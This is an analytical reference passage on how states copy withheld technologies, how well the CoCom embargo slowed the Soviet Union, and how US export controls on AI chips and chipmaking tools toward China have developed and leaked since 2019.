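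By 1985 the intelligence evidence suggested that equipment mattered too. The Pentagon credited smuggled machines with most of the Soviet progress in chips, although its figures for that progress were weak. Submarine propellers are a clearer example. According to Gilli and Gilli, the Soviets learned from John Walker's spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet propellers, but their own milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. In 1987 American analysts found much better propellers on Soviet submarines, and an investigation established that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviets advanced milling machines. This sequence suggests but doesn't prove that the Soviets needed the machines as well as the stolen information.

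The Bucy panel had itself put key manufacturing and test equipment among the things to protect, with good reason, because people can use a machine to benefit from its makers' skill without having that skill themselves. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine. A chipmaker that buys a lithography machine likewise benefits from decades of other people's practice. If it cannot buy the machine, it has to acquire the skill as well as the materials.

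### Four attempts to copy under denial

The table uses dates from earlier in this reference for four technologies that their owners tried to withhold. The dates for volume production and parity are rougher than those for a first test or flight.

| Attempt | What the copier had | Start | Working copy | Volume production | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb | A spy's diagram and description | 1945 | 1949 | Early 1950s | 1970s, by size of stockpile |
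| Soviet Tu-4 bomber | Three American B-29s | 1945 | 1947 | About 1949 | Not reached with this aircraft |
| Pakistani gas centrifuges | Designs and a metallurgist from the Netherlands | About 1975 | About 1978 | Mid-1980s | Not reached, and not needed |
| Chinese WS-10 fighter engine | Foreign engines to study | Late 1980s | Early 2000s | About 2010 | Not reached by 2020 |

The Tu-4 bomber was the quickest of these copies to make. Three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East in 1944, and the Soviet Union kept them. Stalin told the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the aircraft exactly. Tupolev's bureau dismantled one, and the first Tu-4 flew in May 1947, about two years after work began. The copy was not exact, since it used Soviet engines and Soviet mills rolled aluminium sheet in metric thicknesses rather than fractions of an inch. But Tupolev could draw on an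 industry that had just built tens of thousands of warplanes, and it went on to make more than 800 Tu-4s. By the time the bomber entered service in 1949, the United States was already flying prototypes of jet bombers.

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift to the wall, leaving the gas near the middle slightly richer in the lighter uranium that bombs need. Each machine separates only a little, so a plant passes the gas through many in turn. Pakistan's centrifuge program began with Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, the European enrichment company.

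Khan's designs may not have been essential. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) examines centrifuge programmes in twenty countries and argues that nearly any state could build the basic 1960s machine without foreign help or controlled materials. Kemp found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal staff and equipment, and that access to technology stopped being a real constraint in the 1970s and 1980s (Nextgov, *Expert*, 2014). Kemp also found that existing policies would not have prevented past programmes (MIT News, *3 Questions*), and therefore wanted governments to rely less on denying supplies and more on changing what states want (LobeLog, *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*).

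Iraq is a difficult case for Kemp. It bought vacuum furnaces, a press for shaping explosives, high-speed cameras and computer programs, mostly from Western companies, and spent heavily from the mid-1970s to 1991. MacKenzie attributes its failure largely to a shortage of skilled people, which held back both uranium enrichment and weapon design. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 had also closed off what may have been an easier route through plutonium. A state may therefore be able to build a centrifuge but not an enrichment plant or a bomb. Pakistan reportedly took several years to master implosion even with a proven Chinese design. One American official said that having a recipe "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". A survey of countries that tried is also weaker evidence about the many that never did.

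Fighter engines took much longer to copy. Turbine blades spin in gas hot enough to melt ordinary alloys, and makers grow the best ones as single crystals of metal. Hackaday's *80 Years From Invention, China Is Struggling With Jet Engines* (2020) notes that spies can steal blueprints fairly easily, but that data on metals and production processes are harder to get. Chip copyists had the same trouble. In mid-2020, production models of the J-20, China's stealth fighter, still seemed to use Russian engines, though China has since fitted its own. Reliability is harder to achieve than thrust, and The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) notes that a failure rate of 0.1% is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter.

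Gilli and Gilli explain such delays by complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. More components create many more ways for them to interfere with each other. Engineers learn to fix these faults through long testing, so the knowledge ends up spread across a whole organisation. Ordinary industry also helps less than it once did. Car makers could switch to making aircraft in the First World War, but no commercial firm has the machine tools that military engines now require.

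"Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) relies mainly on a comparison between a battleship and a stealth fighter. Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, which made all other battleships obsolete, in 1906, and Germany matched it within three to five years. China's stealth fighter was still inferior to the American F-22 twenty years after the programme began, despite far greater economic growth than Germany's and extensive cyber espionage. But the two cases differ in much more than the complexity of the weapons. Germany could buy a British rangefinder to test against its own and had Krupp, whose armour plate was better than Britain's, whereas Western governments have restricted arms sales to China since 1989.

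### Why some copies came quickly

The bomb and the centrifuge were relatively quick to copy, partly because a few bombs or many poor centrifuges were enough. Four atomic bombs change a country's strategic position, whatever they cost, and a country whose centrifuges do a tenth of the work of the best foreign machines can build ten times as many. By contrast, an air force needs hundreds of engines that run reliably for years, and a computer industry needs millions of chips at a price customers will pay.

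Copying also works better when the technology changes slowly. The 1945 bomb was just as destructive in 1949, and Kemp points out that the technology for making nuclear weapons has barely changed while most countries' industries have improved. The B-29 was a good aircraft to copy in 1945, but it was dated by the time the copy was in service. AI chips become dated even faster, because their makers replace them every year or two.

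The number of suppliers that must improve together may matter most for lithography. Suppose that n suppliers start at the same time, that each needs m years on average to master its part, and that their times vary independently (following what statisticians call an exponential distribution). The average wait until the last one finishes is

m × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n).

If m, the average time per supplier, is two years, ten suppliers working at once take 5.9 years on average and a hundred take 10.4, so the wait grows slowly with their number. If each needs the previous supplier's product to begin, the times add up, and ten suppliers take twenty years. Real delays are not independent, and money can shorten them, so the figures only illustrate the difference. They suggest that the number of steps that have to wait for one another is a bigger obstacle to copying ASML than its total of 5,100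 suppliers. At Yerevan, for example, poor base metal alone held back a whole memory plant.

Hiring experienced people saves time, but how much depends on what they know. One visit could be enough to copy a TEA laser, but Barr and Sarant had no chip-making skills to bring to the Soviet Union. No one person can know all of a modern system. Gilli and Gilli note that more than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35 fighter, so a defector could supply only a fraction of the knowledge. A group from different specialities can supply more, which is why reports of former ASML engineers working in China matter. Even so, Britain's group of more than twenty had gaps that took years to fill.

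### What so few cases can prove

Four cases are too few to separate four explanations. The engine, which took long to copy, differs from the bomber, which was copied quickly, in its number of suppliers, its reliability requirements and its date, and any of these could account for the delay. All four copiers eventually succeeded. Historians write more about successes, so a table like this leaves out the programmes that gave up, and adding Iraq makes the average wait longer.

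The time a copy took also depends on the starting date chosen. The Soviet Union had a small bomb project during the war, so counting from 1943 instead of 1945 means the bomb took six years, not four. For this kind of reason, MacKenzie refuses to state a typical number of years. The weapon designers he interviewed also had a motive to stress the limits of written knowledge, since many opposed a ban on nuclear tests and the need for judgement was an argument for continued testing. He points out that the minority who favoured a ban agreed with them about tacit knowledge. The cases are more useful for ruling out extreme claims than for estimating a typical time. They show that documents alone are not enough for a quick copy, and that determined states often succeed within a decade when they need only a few units of something that does not change.

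### Simulation and digital records

The older cases come from a time when most knowledge was on paper or in people's heads. Factories now record machine settings automatically, and a thief can copy the records in bulk. Simulations can also replace some trial and error. Both changes should make technologies faster to copy, but there is little evidence on how much faster.

Nuclear weapons are the best-studied example, since their designers have had some of the world's fastest computers for decades. An American design program of the 1980s had between 100,000 and a million lines of code. Designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that such programs explained at best 95% of the physics and sometimes only half. The designers adjusted the programs to fit past tests and considered a prediction good if it was within 25% of the actual explosive yield. A country that steals such a program therefore gets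 some of the experience from those tests, but it may not know where the program is wrong. The makers of the F-18 also had to solve one of the aircraft's problems through flight tests after simulation failed.

Trying to copy something can reveal tacit knowledge. *Replication after Collins*, a study of psychologists repeating one another's experiments, observes that replication makes researchers think about the role of skill and experience. Collins saw an early version of this in the 1970s, when a journal published a TEA laser design with scale drawings and part numbers. A laboratory that set out to follow the design still began by telephoning the inventors to check the measurements.

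In 2019 Gilli and Gilli judged that artificial intelligence could complement human intuition in weapon design but not replace it. AI systems have become far more capable since then, so the judgement is a weak guide to the next decade. The need for physical trials is a more lasting obstacle. Better software can reduce the number of trials, but someone still has to run the furnace or test engine and measure the result, which takes equipment that an embargo may be withholding.

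## How much of the Soviet lag was due to the embargo

Soviet chipmakers and computer builders were short of good machines, pure materials and experienced people. CoCom's embargo kept some of these from them, and the planned economy failed to supply others. Some historians also blame the decision to copy Western designs, which they think would have kept the Soviets behind no matter what they could buy. How much each cause contributed matters for today's controls on AI chips, because an embargo that slowed a badly run industry may slow a well-run one much less.

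Nobody can simply divide the years of lag among these causes. Suppose a factory needs a Western machine and very pure metal before it can make a new chip. The embargo delays the machine by four years, and the domestic metal industry needs six years to improve. Lifting the embargo would save no time, because the factory would still be waiting for metal. Better metal alone would save two years, and doing both would save six. So the embargo caused no delay given the metal industry the factory had, but it would have caused a four-year delay if the metal had been good from the start. Much of the dispute about CoCom comes from one side giving the first kind of answer and the other side giving the second.

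### The case for the embargo

In 1987 a National Academies panel argued that denying the Soviet Union Western products should work because it would make Soviet weapons harder to improve and force the country to spend its own research money, including on dead ends that Western laboratories had already explored.

In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export controls, estimated that controls on Soviet electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025), which reports the estimate, gives no method for it, and the wording could mean either that the controls added two to five years or that they added part of a lead that long. On the first reading, the top of the range looks too high, because the Soviet microprocessors that appeared between 1977 and 1979 were about four years behind their American models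 in total. Mountain must then have counted quality and volume as well, or overestimated. He also had an obvious interest in finding that the controls worked.

The economist Philip Hanson was more cautious, concluding in a 1981 book that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development, as Lind and Mastanduno report. His later chapter in *The Soviet Union's acquisition of Western technology after Stalin* describes a competing constraint, a shortage of hard currency. Soviet factory managers wanted to import Western machines because domestic suppliers were late and careless, and because the plan covered the cost of anything it included. Planners had to ration dollars and marks, which were also needed to buy grain. The embargo therefore prevented only the purchases that planners would otherwise have funded.

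The other weakness in the case for the embargo is how much got through. According to the National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, the Soviets estimated that about 70% of the items their collectors acquired in the late 1970s were subject to export controls. The share was apparently much the same in the early 1980s, after the West had tightened the rules, though collectors may have acquired fewer items in total. But it's hard to argue both that the leaks did great damage and that the embargo was the main reason the Soviets stayed behind.

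### The planned economy

In March 1985 the CIA listed nine reasons for the Soviet lag in computers, and the embargo was not among them. Planners could not adjust quickly when a design changed, which left factories short of parts. Secrecy kept engineers from learning what others had already done, so they repeated the work. Design institutes worked so separately from factories that some products had to be redesigned before they could be made. Customers got little help with installation or repairs, and ministries fought over jurisdiction. Some officials also feared that computers would weaken the state's control of information.

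The omission is weaker evidence than it looks. In the same paper, the CIA expected Soviet progress to depend heavily on Western and Japanese hardware and software, which implies that access to them mattered. Its analysts may also have taken for granted an embargo that was already 36 years old.

Thane Gustafson's 1981 RAND study is a better test because it looks at industries where the Soviets could buy a great deal from the West. They imported complete plants for chemicals, cars and farm machinery, and their imports of Western metalworking machinery rose from 316 million rubles in 1970 to 594 million in 1975. Yet the chemical and machine-tool industries did not learn to develop the next generation of technology themselves, and they had little success duplicating what they had imported. Gustafson concluded that in lagging industries like these, the effects of the Soviets' own obstacles "dwarf"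 those of the strictest embargo the West could devise. Hanson's work on the chemical industry fits this conclusion. In one case, British exporters had to rewrite a plant's operating instructions because its managers wanted to know which way to turn a valve, how many times, and with how many hands.

Soviet industry learned quickly in welding, heavy electrical equipment and heavy vehicles, where it was already competent. Gustafson attributed this to steady political priority, demanding customers and, in some fields, rival design teams. For a truck plant's foundry, the Soviets kept a large, rotating group of their best engineers at the American firm Pullman, where they learned to organise design, assembly and quality control. Gustafson therefore supported controls in military fields, where the Soviets could make good use of the technology they obtained, and doubted the value of extending controls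 much further.

Soviet leaders bought Western plants for the industries that were in most trouble, so the poor results partly reflect where those industries started. A ministry that buys a whole fertiliser plant may also want only the fertiliser and not care about learning to build plants, which Gustafson accepted could be a rational choice. He called his evidence on the failed copies anecdotal, and he could not tell whether poor engineering or poor incentives had caused the failures.

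Even goods that got past CoCom were often wasted. Galeev and Sastry found in Soviet archives that a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee were all pursuing the same IBM computer. Soviet agencies routinely outbid one another, which raised prices without sending machines where they were most useful.

### Whether copying fixed the lag in place

The historian Chris Miller concludes that copying "condemned" the Soviets to backwardness, because Western firms had moved on by the time a copy was ready. Cappiello (2010), in *Minding the Gap*, dates the mistake to 1967, when the Soviet leadership passed a resolution that made foreign computers part of its plan to expand production. The resolution came within months of an American decision to allow licences for low-performance computer production lines in Eastern Europe. Cappiello argues that the two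 decisions were connected, and that once Western technology looked available, planners moved money away from their own computer research and became dependent on their rivals. If so, relaxing the embargo may have set the Soviets back more than enforcing it did.

The dates cast doubt on this account of Ryad. The ministry had ordered its pilot design in 1966, so the planners were already heading that way. Cappiello also quotes M. K. Sulim, the former deputy minister, as saying that of two possible paths "we chose the wrong one". But Sulim had backed the proposal to work with European firms in 1969, so the path he preferred may have been to copy a British computer with British help rather than to design a Soviet one. If so, the embargo and the copying made each other worse, because the planners chose the one supplier whose government would not let it help them.

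Copying sets a minimum lag. Soviet engineers needed three years or more to adapt an American chip, which was at least half of the lag in microprocessors that the CIA estimated in 1985. Some of that time would have been necessary even without an embargo. The National Academies panel noted that American companies took considerable time to duplicate their own products in foreign subsidiaries, even though they had every process detail and all the equipment.

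Machines that the Soviets designed themselves were no closer to the frontier. Their nearest equivalent to a supercomputer was the Elbrus, a Moscow design similar to an American Burroughs machine of 1970 but much more ambitious. The CIA did not expect a true Soviet supercomputer before 1985, nine years after the first American one, whereas the copied mainframes were seven to eight years behind. The comparison is a little unfair to the Elbrus, since a supercomputer needs the fastest chips and Soviet industry was weak at making them. The Soviets also stayed about five years behind in magnetic-core memory, even though American makers were giving it up during the 1970s. They should have caught up if they were held back only by waiting for new designs, which suggests that production was the larger problem.

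The panel judged that reliance on Western technology, together with the way the Soviets organised their science, may have preserved or even widened the gap. It did not estimate the size of this effect.

### Comparing products, periods and countries

The pattern of the Soviet lag suggests that the embargo was not its main cause. CoCom members banned weapons sales outright but allowed case-by-case sales of civilian goods with military uses, so a lag caused mainly by the embargo should have been largest in weapons. Yet the National Academies panel found the Soviets five to ten years behind in most of these dual-use technologies, while many of the weapons they had in service were as modern as the West's. The priority given to weapons, along with espionage, explains the difference better than the embargo does. Central planning is also an incomplete explanation, since the same system built both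 the missiles and the unreliable computers.

Changes in the controls over time support the same conclusion. The United States relaxed its controls in 1969 and tightened them again about ten years later. Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, observe that the gap did not close in between, and they think internal failures were the likelier reason. They add that studies looking for an effect of the controls on Soviet technology found little evidence of one. But the relaxation was partial, and advanced computers stayed on the lists throughout. Ten years is also a short time for an industry to absorb new equipment, particularly when the leading country is advancing quickly. This evidence would be much stronger if CoCom had dropped its controls on chips altogether.

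East Germany was under the same embargo and also had a planned economy, and its ES-1040 was the most reliable Ryad. But East German computers did not appear sooner than Soviet ones. The CIA dated the first deliveries of East Germany's ES-1055 and the Soviet ES-1045, both in the second Ryad family, to 1979. The Soviet machine was faster, at 650,000 operations a second against 450,000. Better manufacturing seems to have improved quality without shortening the lag. However, the Ryad partners planned the family together, so their common timetable may explain why the dates match. The embargo was also probably looser in practice for East German engineers, because they had contacts with West German firms.

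Together, the comparisons suggest that most of the lag had domestic causes, though the embargo may have delayed the Soviets by a few years in particular products. They cannot support a figure as exact as Mountain's.

### How CoCom wore down

The embargo changed a great deal in its 45 years. Lind and Mastanduno say CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members had settled on a narrow list. CoCom kept three lists, covering munitions, atomic goods and industrial goods with military uses. By 1985 the British version of the industrial list filled 62 closely printed pages, about 40 of them on electronics, computing and telecommunications. Hanson says the delegates in Paris were reviewing about 100 proposed sales a week.

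The lists grew partly because it was hard to say that any technology had only civilian uses. In the Texas National Security Review interview *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China*, Mastanduno gives the example of supercomputers. Members agreed to withhold them, but American officials also wanted to control personal computers, because the Soviets might have strung them together to get some of the same capacity. The allies replied that people could buy personal computers on any street corner. Items were also added for political reasons. After Soviet troops drove into Afghanistan in trucks from a plant with Western equipment, American politicians asked why the West had helped build the plant.

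While the lists grew, members also granted more exceptions. A government could ask to sell a listed item if it had lost its military importance or was unlikely to reach the military. During the détente of the 1970s exceptions ran into the thousands a year, and the United States also asked for them. The Nixon administration let an American firm, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviets precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably helped them build more accurate missile guidance. The National Academies cited such grinders as "keystone equipment", machines that help a buyer a lot even in small numbers because each one makes many other things. According to The Insider's *Stealing for the Soviet Union*, the looser rules also helped the KGB set up front companies.

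In the Toshiba and Kongsberg affair, one breach led to another. Toshiba Machine had turned down Soviet requests for advanced milling machines, but it reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling similar ones. The French government later said that its machines were only slightly above the limits, that détente had been in fashion and that CoCom did not work very well. Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state company, then sold the machines to the Soviets. Galeev and Sastry report that Japan's trade ministry registered the machines as older, uncontrolled models, and that the Norwegian trade ministry listed Norway's part of the order as spares for a civilian plant. The suppliers kept updating the software in Soviet facilities between 1982 and 1984. The machines went to the Leningrad shipyard that made the quieter submarine propellers.

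Washington responded by sanctioning the suppliers. Galeev and Sastry think this was the only evasion that drew a strong American response, partly because Americans were already worried about Japanese competition. Other CoCom members could not punish breaches in the same way, because only the United States tried to control its goods after foreign buyers resold them.

That power caused the worst quarrel in the alliance. After Poland's government declared martial law in December 1981, Washington imposed sanctions that also covered European firms supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the firms to fulfil their contracts anyway, and the sanctions had almost no effect on the Soviet Union. The United States had little trade of its own to withhold. By Gustafson's figures, its high-technology exports to the Soviet Union in 1979 were worth $183 million, about a tenth of what West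 Germany, France and Japan sold the Soviets in advanced machinery.

As the Cold War ended, CoCom's members lost their common reason for the embargo. The Heritage Foundation, which wanted strict controls, complained in a paper from CoCom's last years that restrictions were already easing and that West Germany in particular was challenging American leadership. CoCom disbanded in 1994, and a looser body, the Wassenaar Arrangement, followed in 1996. Its 42 members, including Russia, share a list of sensitive goods and information about sales, but each government decides for itself what to export.

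### Applying the lesson to China

Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from this history. First, lists of controlled goods tend to grow, which weakens enforcement and tempts suppliers to defect. Second, a determined target obtains key technologies anyway, and they think the present controls leak as CoCom's did. Third, CoCom's members quarrelled even though they had a formal organisation, a shared enemy close by and little trade to lose, since trade with the Soviet bloc never exceeded about 10% of their total. China, by contrast, is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and it can retaliate by withholding critical minerals. The Jamestown Foundation (2023), which considers the Cold War controls a success, agrees that the isolation of the communist economies made the controls much easier to run.

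Lind and Mastanduno's most important claim is that China absorbs technology far better than the Soviet Union did. If the planned economy caused most of the Soviet lag, then a rival without that handicap should catch up sooner under the same controls. They point out that China has about 80% of the world's exports of solar cells and a similar share of lithium-ion batteries. Levin and colleagues accept that Chinese firms use foreign technology better than Soviet firms did, but argue that China has some of the same organisational problems, and that these may protect the American lead more than any export rule.

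Solar cells and batteries are also weak evidence about an embargo, because neither was embargoed. Lind and Mastanduno themselves report that China's solar industry drew on Australian researchers and Californian investors. Like Soviet failures in chemicals, the industry's success shows how well a country's firms use technology they can buy. Fighter engines are a closer parallel to lithography, because Western governments restricted military sales. China took roughly two decades to get from starting its WS-10 engine to producing it in volume.

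Today's chokepoints may hold better than CoCom's did for other reasons too. Several countries could make many of the items on CoCom's lists, but only ASML sells EUV machines, and anyone trying to copy them would also have to match its thousands of suppliers. Lind and Mastanduno grant that the United States and its closest partners hold the key technology, and they call the semiconductor industry close to ideal for this kind of pressure. But they argue that the West also held the key technology during the Cold War, and its governments still disagreed about how to use it. In the interview, Mastanduno concludes that controls are worth having if the list of controlled items stays short, but that they make "a modest contribution" at best.

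Having only one supplier removes one cause of CoCom's failures. Toshiba sold its machines to the Soviet Union because French firms were already selling theirs, and ASML cannot make that excuse for EUV. Suppliers of simpler tools could still argue that refusing a Chinese order would only send it to a rival, because Nikon competes with ASML in immersion DUV and half a dozen countries make wafer handlers.

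## Export controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools since 2019

Controls on chipmaking tools began in 2019, when the Dutch government did not renew ASML's licence to sell SMIC an EUV machine. Controls on chips came later and have been harder to maintain, because designers can work around numerical thresholds and because American and allied companies want the sales.

| Date | Government | What it newly denied to China |
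|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | EUV machines |
| October 2022 | United States | AI chips above two thresholds; American tools, parts and engineers for advanced fabs |
| July to September 2023 | Japan, Netherlands | More chipmaking tools, including newer immersion DUV machines |
| October 2023 | United States | Weaker AI chips, through tighter thresholds |
| December 2024 | United States | High-bandwidth memory, 24 more kinds of tool, and supplies to about 140 more organisations |
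| November 2026 | United States | Large amounts of rented computing power abroad |

### Thresholds, and chips designed to fit under them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the US export rules. It scores an AI chip by its total processing performance, which is roughly how many trillion operations the chip does per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, scores about 15,800.

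The October 2022 rule required a licence for any chip that both scored 4,800 or more for processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia therefore made the H800 for China, an H100 with its connection speed cut from 900 gigabytes a second to 400. It calculated as fast as the H100 and was slower only when many chips worked together.

BIS closed this gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rule dropped the connection test and added performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so that nobody could avoid the limit by joining several small chips. A chip now needed a licence if it scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368 on 814 square millimetres, a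 density of 2.9, which put it just below the score threshold in the first test and the density threshold in the second.

The H20 also had faster memory than the H100, and fast memory helps a chip answer users' requests even when it calculates slowly. The December 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory did not affect the H20 because they covered memory sold separately, which Chinese firms need for their own processors.

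### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion on unsold stock and orders. In July the government promised the licences, and in August it agreed to grant them in return for 15% of the revenue. By then Beijing was telling Chinese firms to avoid the chip. In December 2025 Washington offered the H200, which scores almost seven times as high as the H20.

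The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into the rules in January. The bureau had presumed it would refuse to license such chips for China, but it would now judge each application separately. Under the conditions listed in the Federal Register, a seller may ship no more than half as much of a product to China as it ships to customers in the United States. Exporters must also show that the sales will not take factory capacity from American orders, and buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

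Washington also reversed an expansion of its trade blacklist. In September 2025 BIS extended the list to cover companies at least half owned by firms already on it, but six weeks later it suspended the change until 9 November 2026, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The suspension was part of a truce in which China postponed its broadest rare-earth controls for a year.

In November 2026 a House committee released licence records whose entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Four of the buyers, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that some recipients were added to the list only after BIS had approved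 their licences.

Beijing also required import licences. *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the two firms had each received 10,000 H200s by August, together about 2% of what BIS had approved. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), Beijing wanted most of each firm's American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, to stay outside the mainland. The House records give Tencent 150,000, so that figure may be too low. At $25,000 to $30,000 per chip, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in its third quarter would amount to 80,000 to 96,000 chips, so either deliveries rose quickly after August or many of the chips went to Chinese firms' data centres abroad.

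### The rule on rented computing power

Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China have needed an American licence to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world. BIS repeated this rule in guidance on 31 May 2026 (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*). But a Chinese company could still use the chips without importing them, by renting them over the internet from a Malaysian company that had bought them.

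The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to firms headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. It also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Chips going to American companies there are exempt if the supplier meets reporting requirements. The rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up worldwide licensing but which the Trump administration never enforced.

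The law firm Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for "significant" at a combined score of 12 million across linked data centres (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). That equals about 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips or 300 of its newer Blackwell chips, far fewer than a leading laboratory uses to train a model. Data centres already above the threshold may face restrictions if they do not obtain a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027.

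The rule has two weak points. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks videos or products for users, but the same chips can train a language model, so enforcement depends on knowing what a customer is running. It also applies only when the supplier has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, although BIS requires thorough checks on customers and their owners.

The administration was divided over how far to go. The Commerce Department's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official name for AI.) *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article relaying CNN, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had challenged Commerce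 Secretary Howard Lutnick in the White House Situation Room earlier that month.

### The bills before Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress was considering adding several chip bills to the annual defence act. The MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in April, would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they refused, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment. The bill would cover more immersion DUV machines than the Dutch rules do and tighten the limits on maintaining machines already in China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

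The servicing clause may matter more than the sales clause. A Chinese fab that expects a sales ban can buy machines early, but it cannot stockpile servicing by ASML's engineers. It can stock spare parts, train its own staff and make simple replacements, so its machines would probably deteriorate gradually rather than stop working at once.

The Chip Security Act aims to curb smuggling by making sellers verify where their chips are, through inspections, company statements or signals from the chip. In the signal method, a server at a known address sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds must come from no more than 1,500 km away. The Semiconductor Industry Association called such tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, said that Nvidia's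 representatives had privately told him the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has no written confirmation. Location checks would not reveal who was renting a chip that stayed in its permitted location.

Both bills gained support after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that American officials have been investigating since 2024. The board reinstated him on 23 November after President Trump vouched for him. Nash (2026) reports in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that the Commerce Department has meanwhile restricted seven Asian firms.

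### Stockpiles and weaker chips

Buyers have usually had time to stock up before BIS's controls take effect, because rules leak, take months to write, or need allies' agreement. In August 2023, two months before BIS tightened the thresholds, the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia's chips for China.

Toolmakers' sales show the same rush. China's share of ASML's machine sales went from 14% in 2022 to 49% in the first half of 2024, although part of the rise came from older orders that ASML had been too busy to fill. The share has since fallen to about 20% of total sales.

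China's most important stockpile is probably high-bandwidth memory. In 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that China had legally bought some 13 million stacks, mostly from Samsung, before the December 2024 rule. That is enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's leading AI chips of the time, at eight stacks each. The estimate comes from the firm's own supply-chain model, and outsiders cannot check it.

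The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that Nvidia expected to sell China more than a million H20s that year. An H20 has 15% of the raw computing power of an H100, so a million of them equal about 150,000 H100s. They compare better with H100s when running models than when training them, because they have fast memory.

### How many chips smugglers move

Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of diversion. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls.

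Court cases show how smuggling works but not how much of it there is. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a Texas scheme that had moved or tried to move at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, with workers replacing Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to an American server maker over about $2.5 billion of servers, some of which had allegedly gone on to China while dummy machines took their place. The second case is more than fifteen times as large as the first, so any total from the courts depends on which schemes investigators found, and it may include allegations that have not been proven.

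In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, used press reports and other scattered evidence to estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central figure of 140,000. At the central figure, if most of the chips were H100s, smuggling brought China about as much raw computing power that year as its legal purchases of H20s. Across the full range, it may have brought anywhere from a tenth as much to twice as much.

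The newest estimate uses trade statistics. Taiwan records the country it ships a server to, while China records the country where the server was made. A server that travels from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China therefore counts as a shipment from Taiwan to China only in China's figures. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, SemiAnalysis, 2026) found that the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports sending to China.

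Much of that gap is legal trade, because the same customs code covers ordinary servers. To separate AI servers from ordinary ones, Nanos and colleagues calculated the average price of the servers coming through Malaysia and Indonesia. It was $350,000 to $450,000, which they think only AI servers can explain. They estimate the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026, which would be roughly 200,000 to 250,000 chips if every server held eight.

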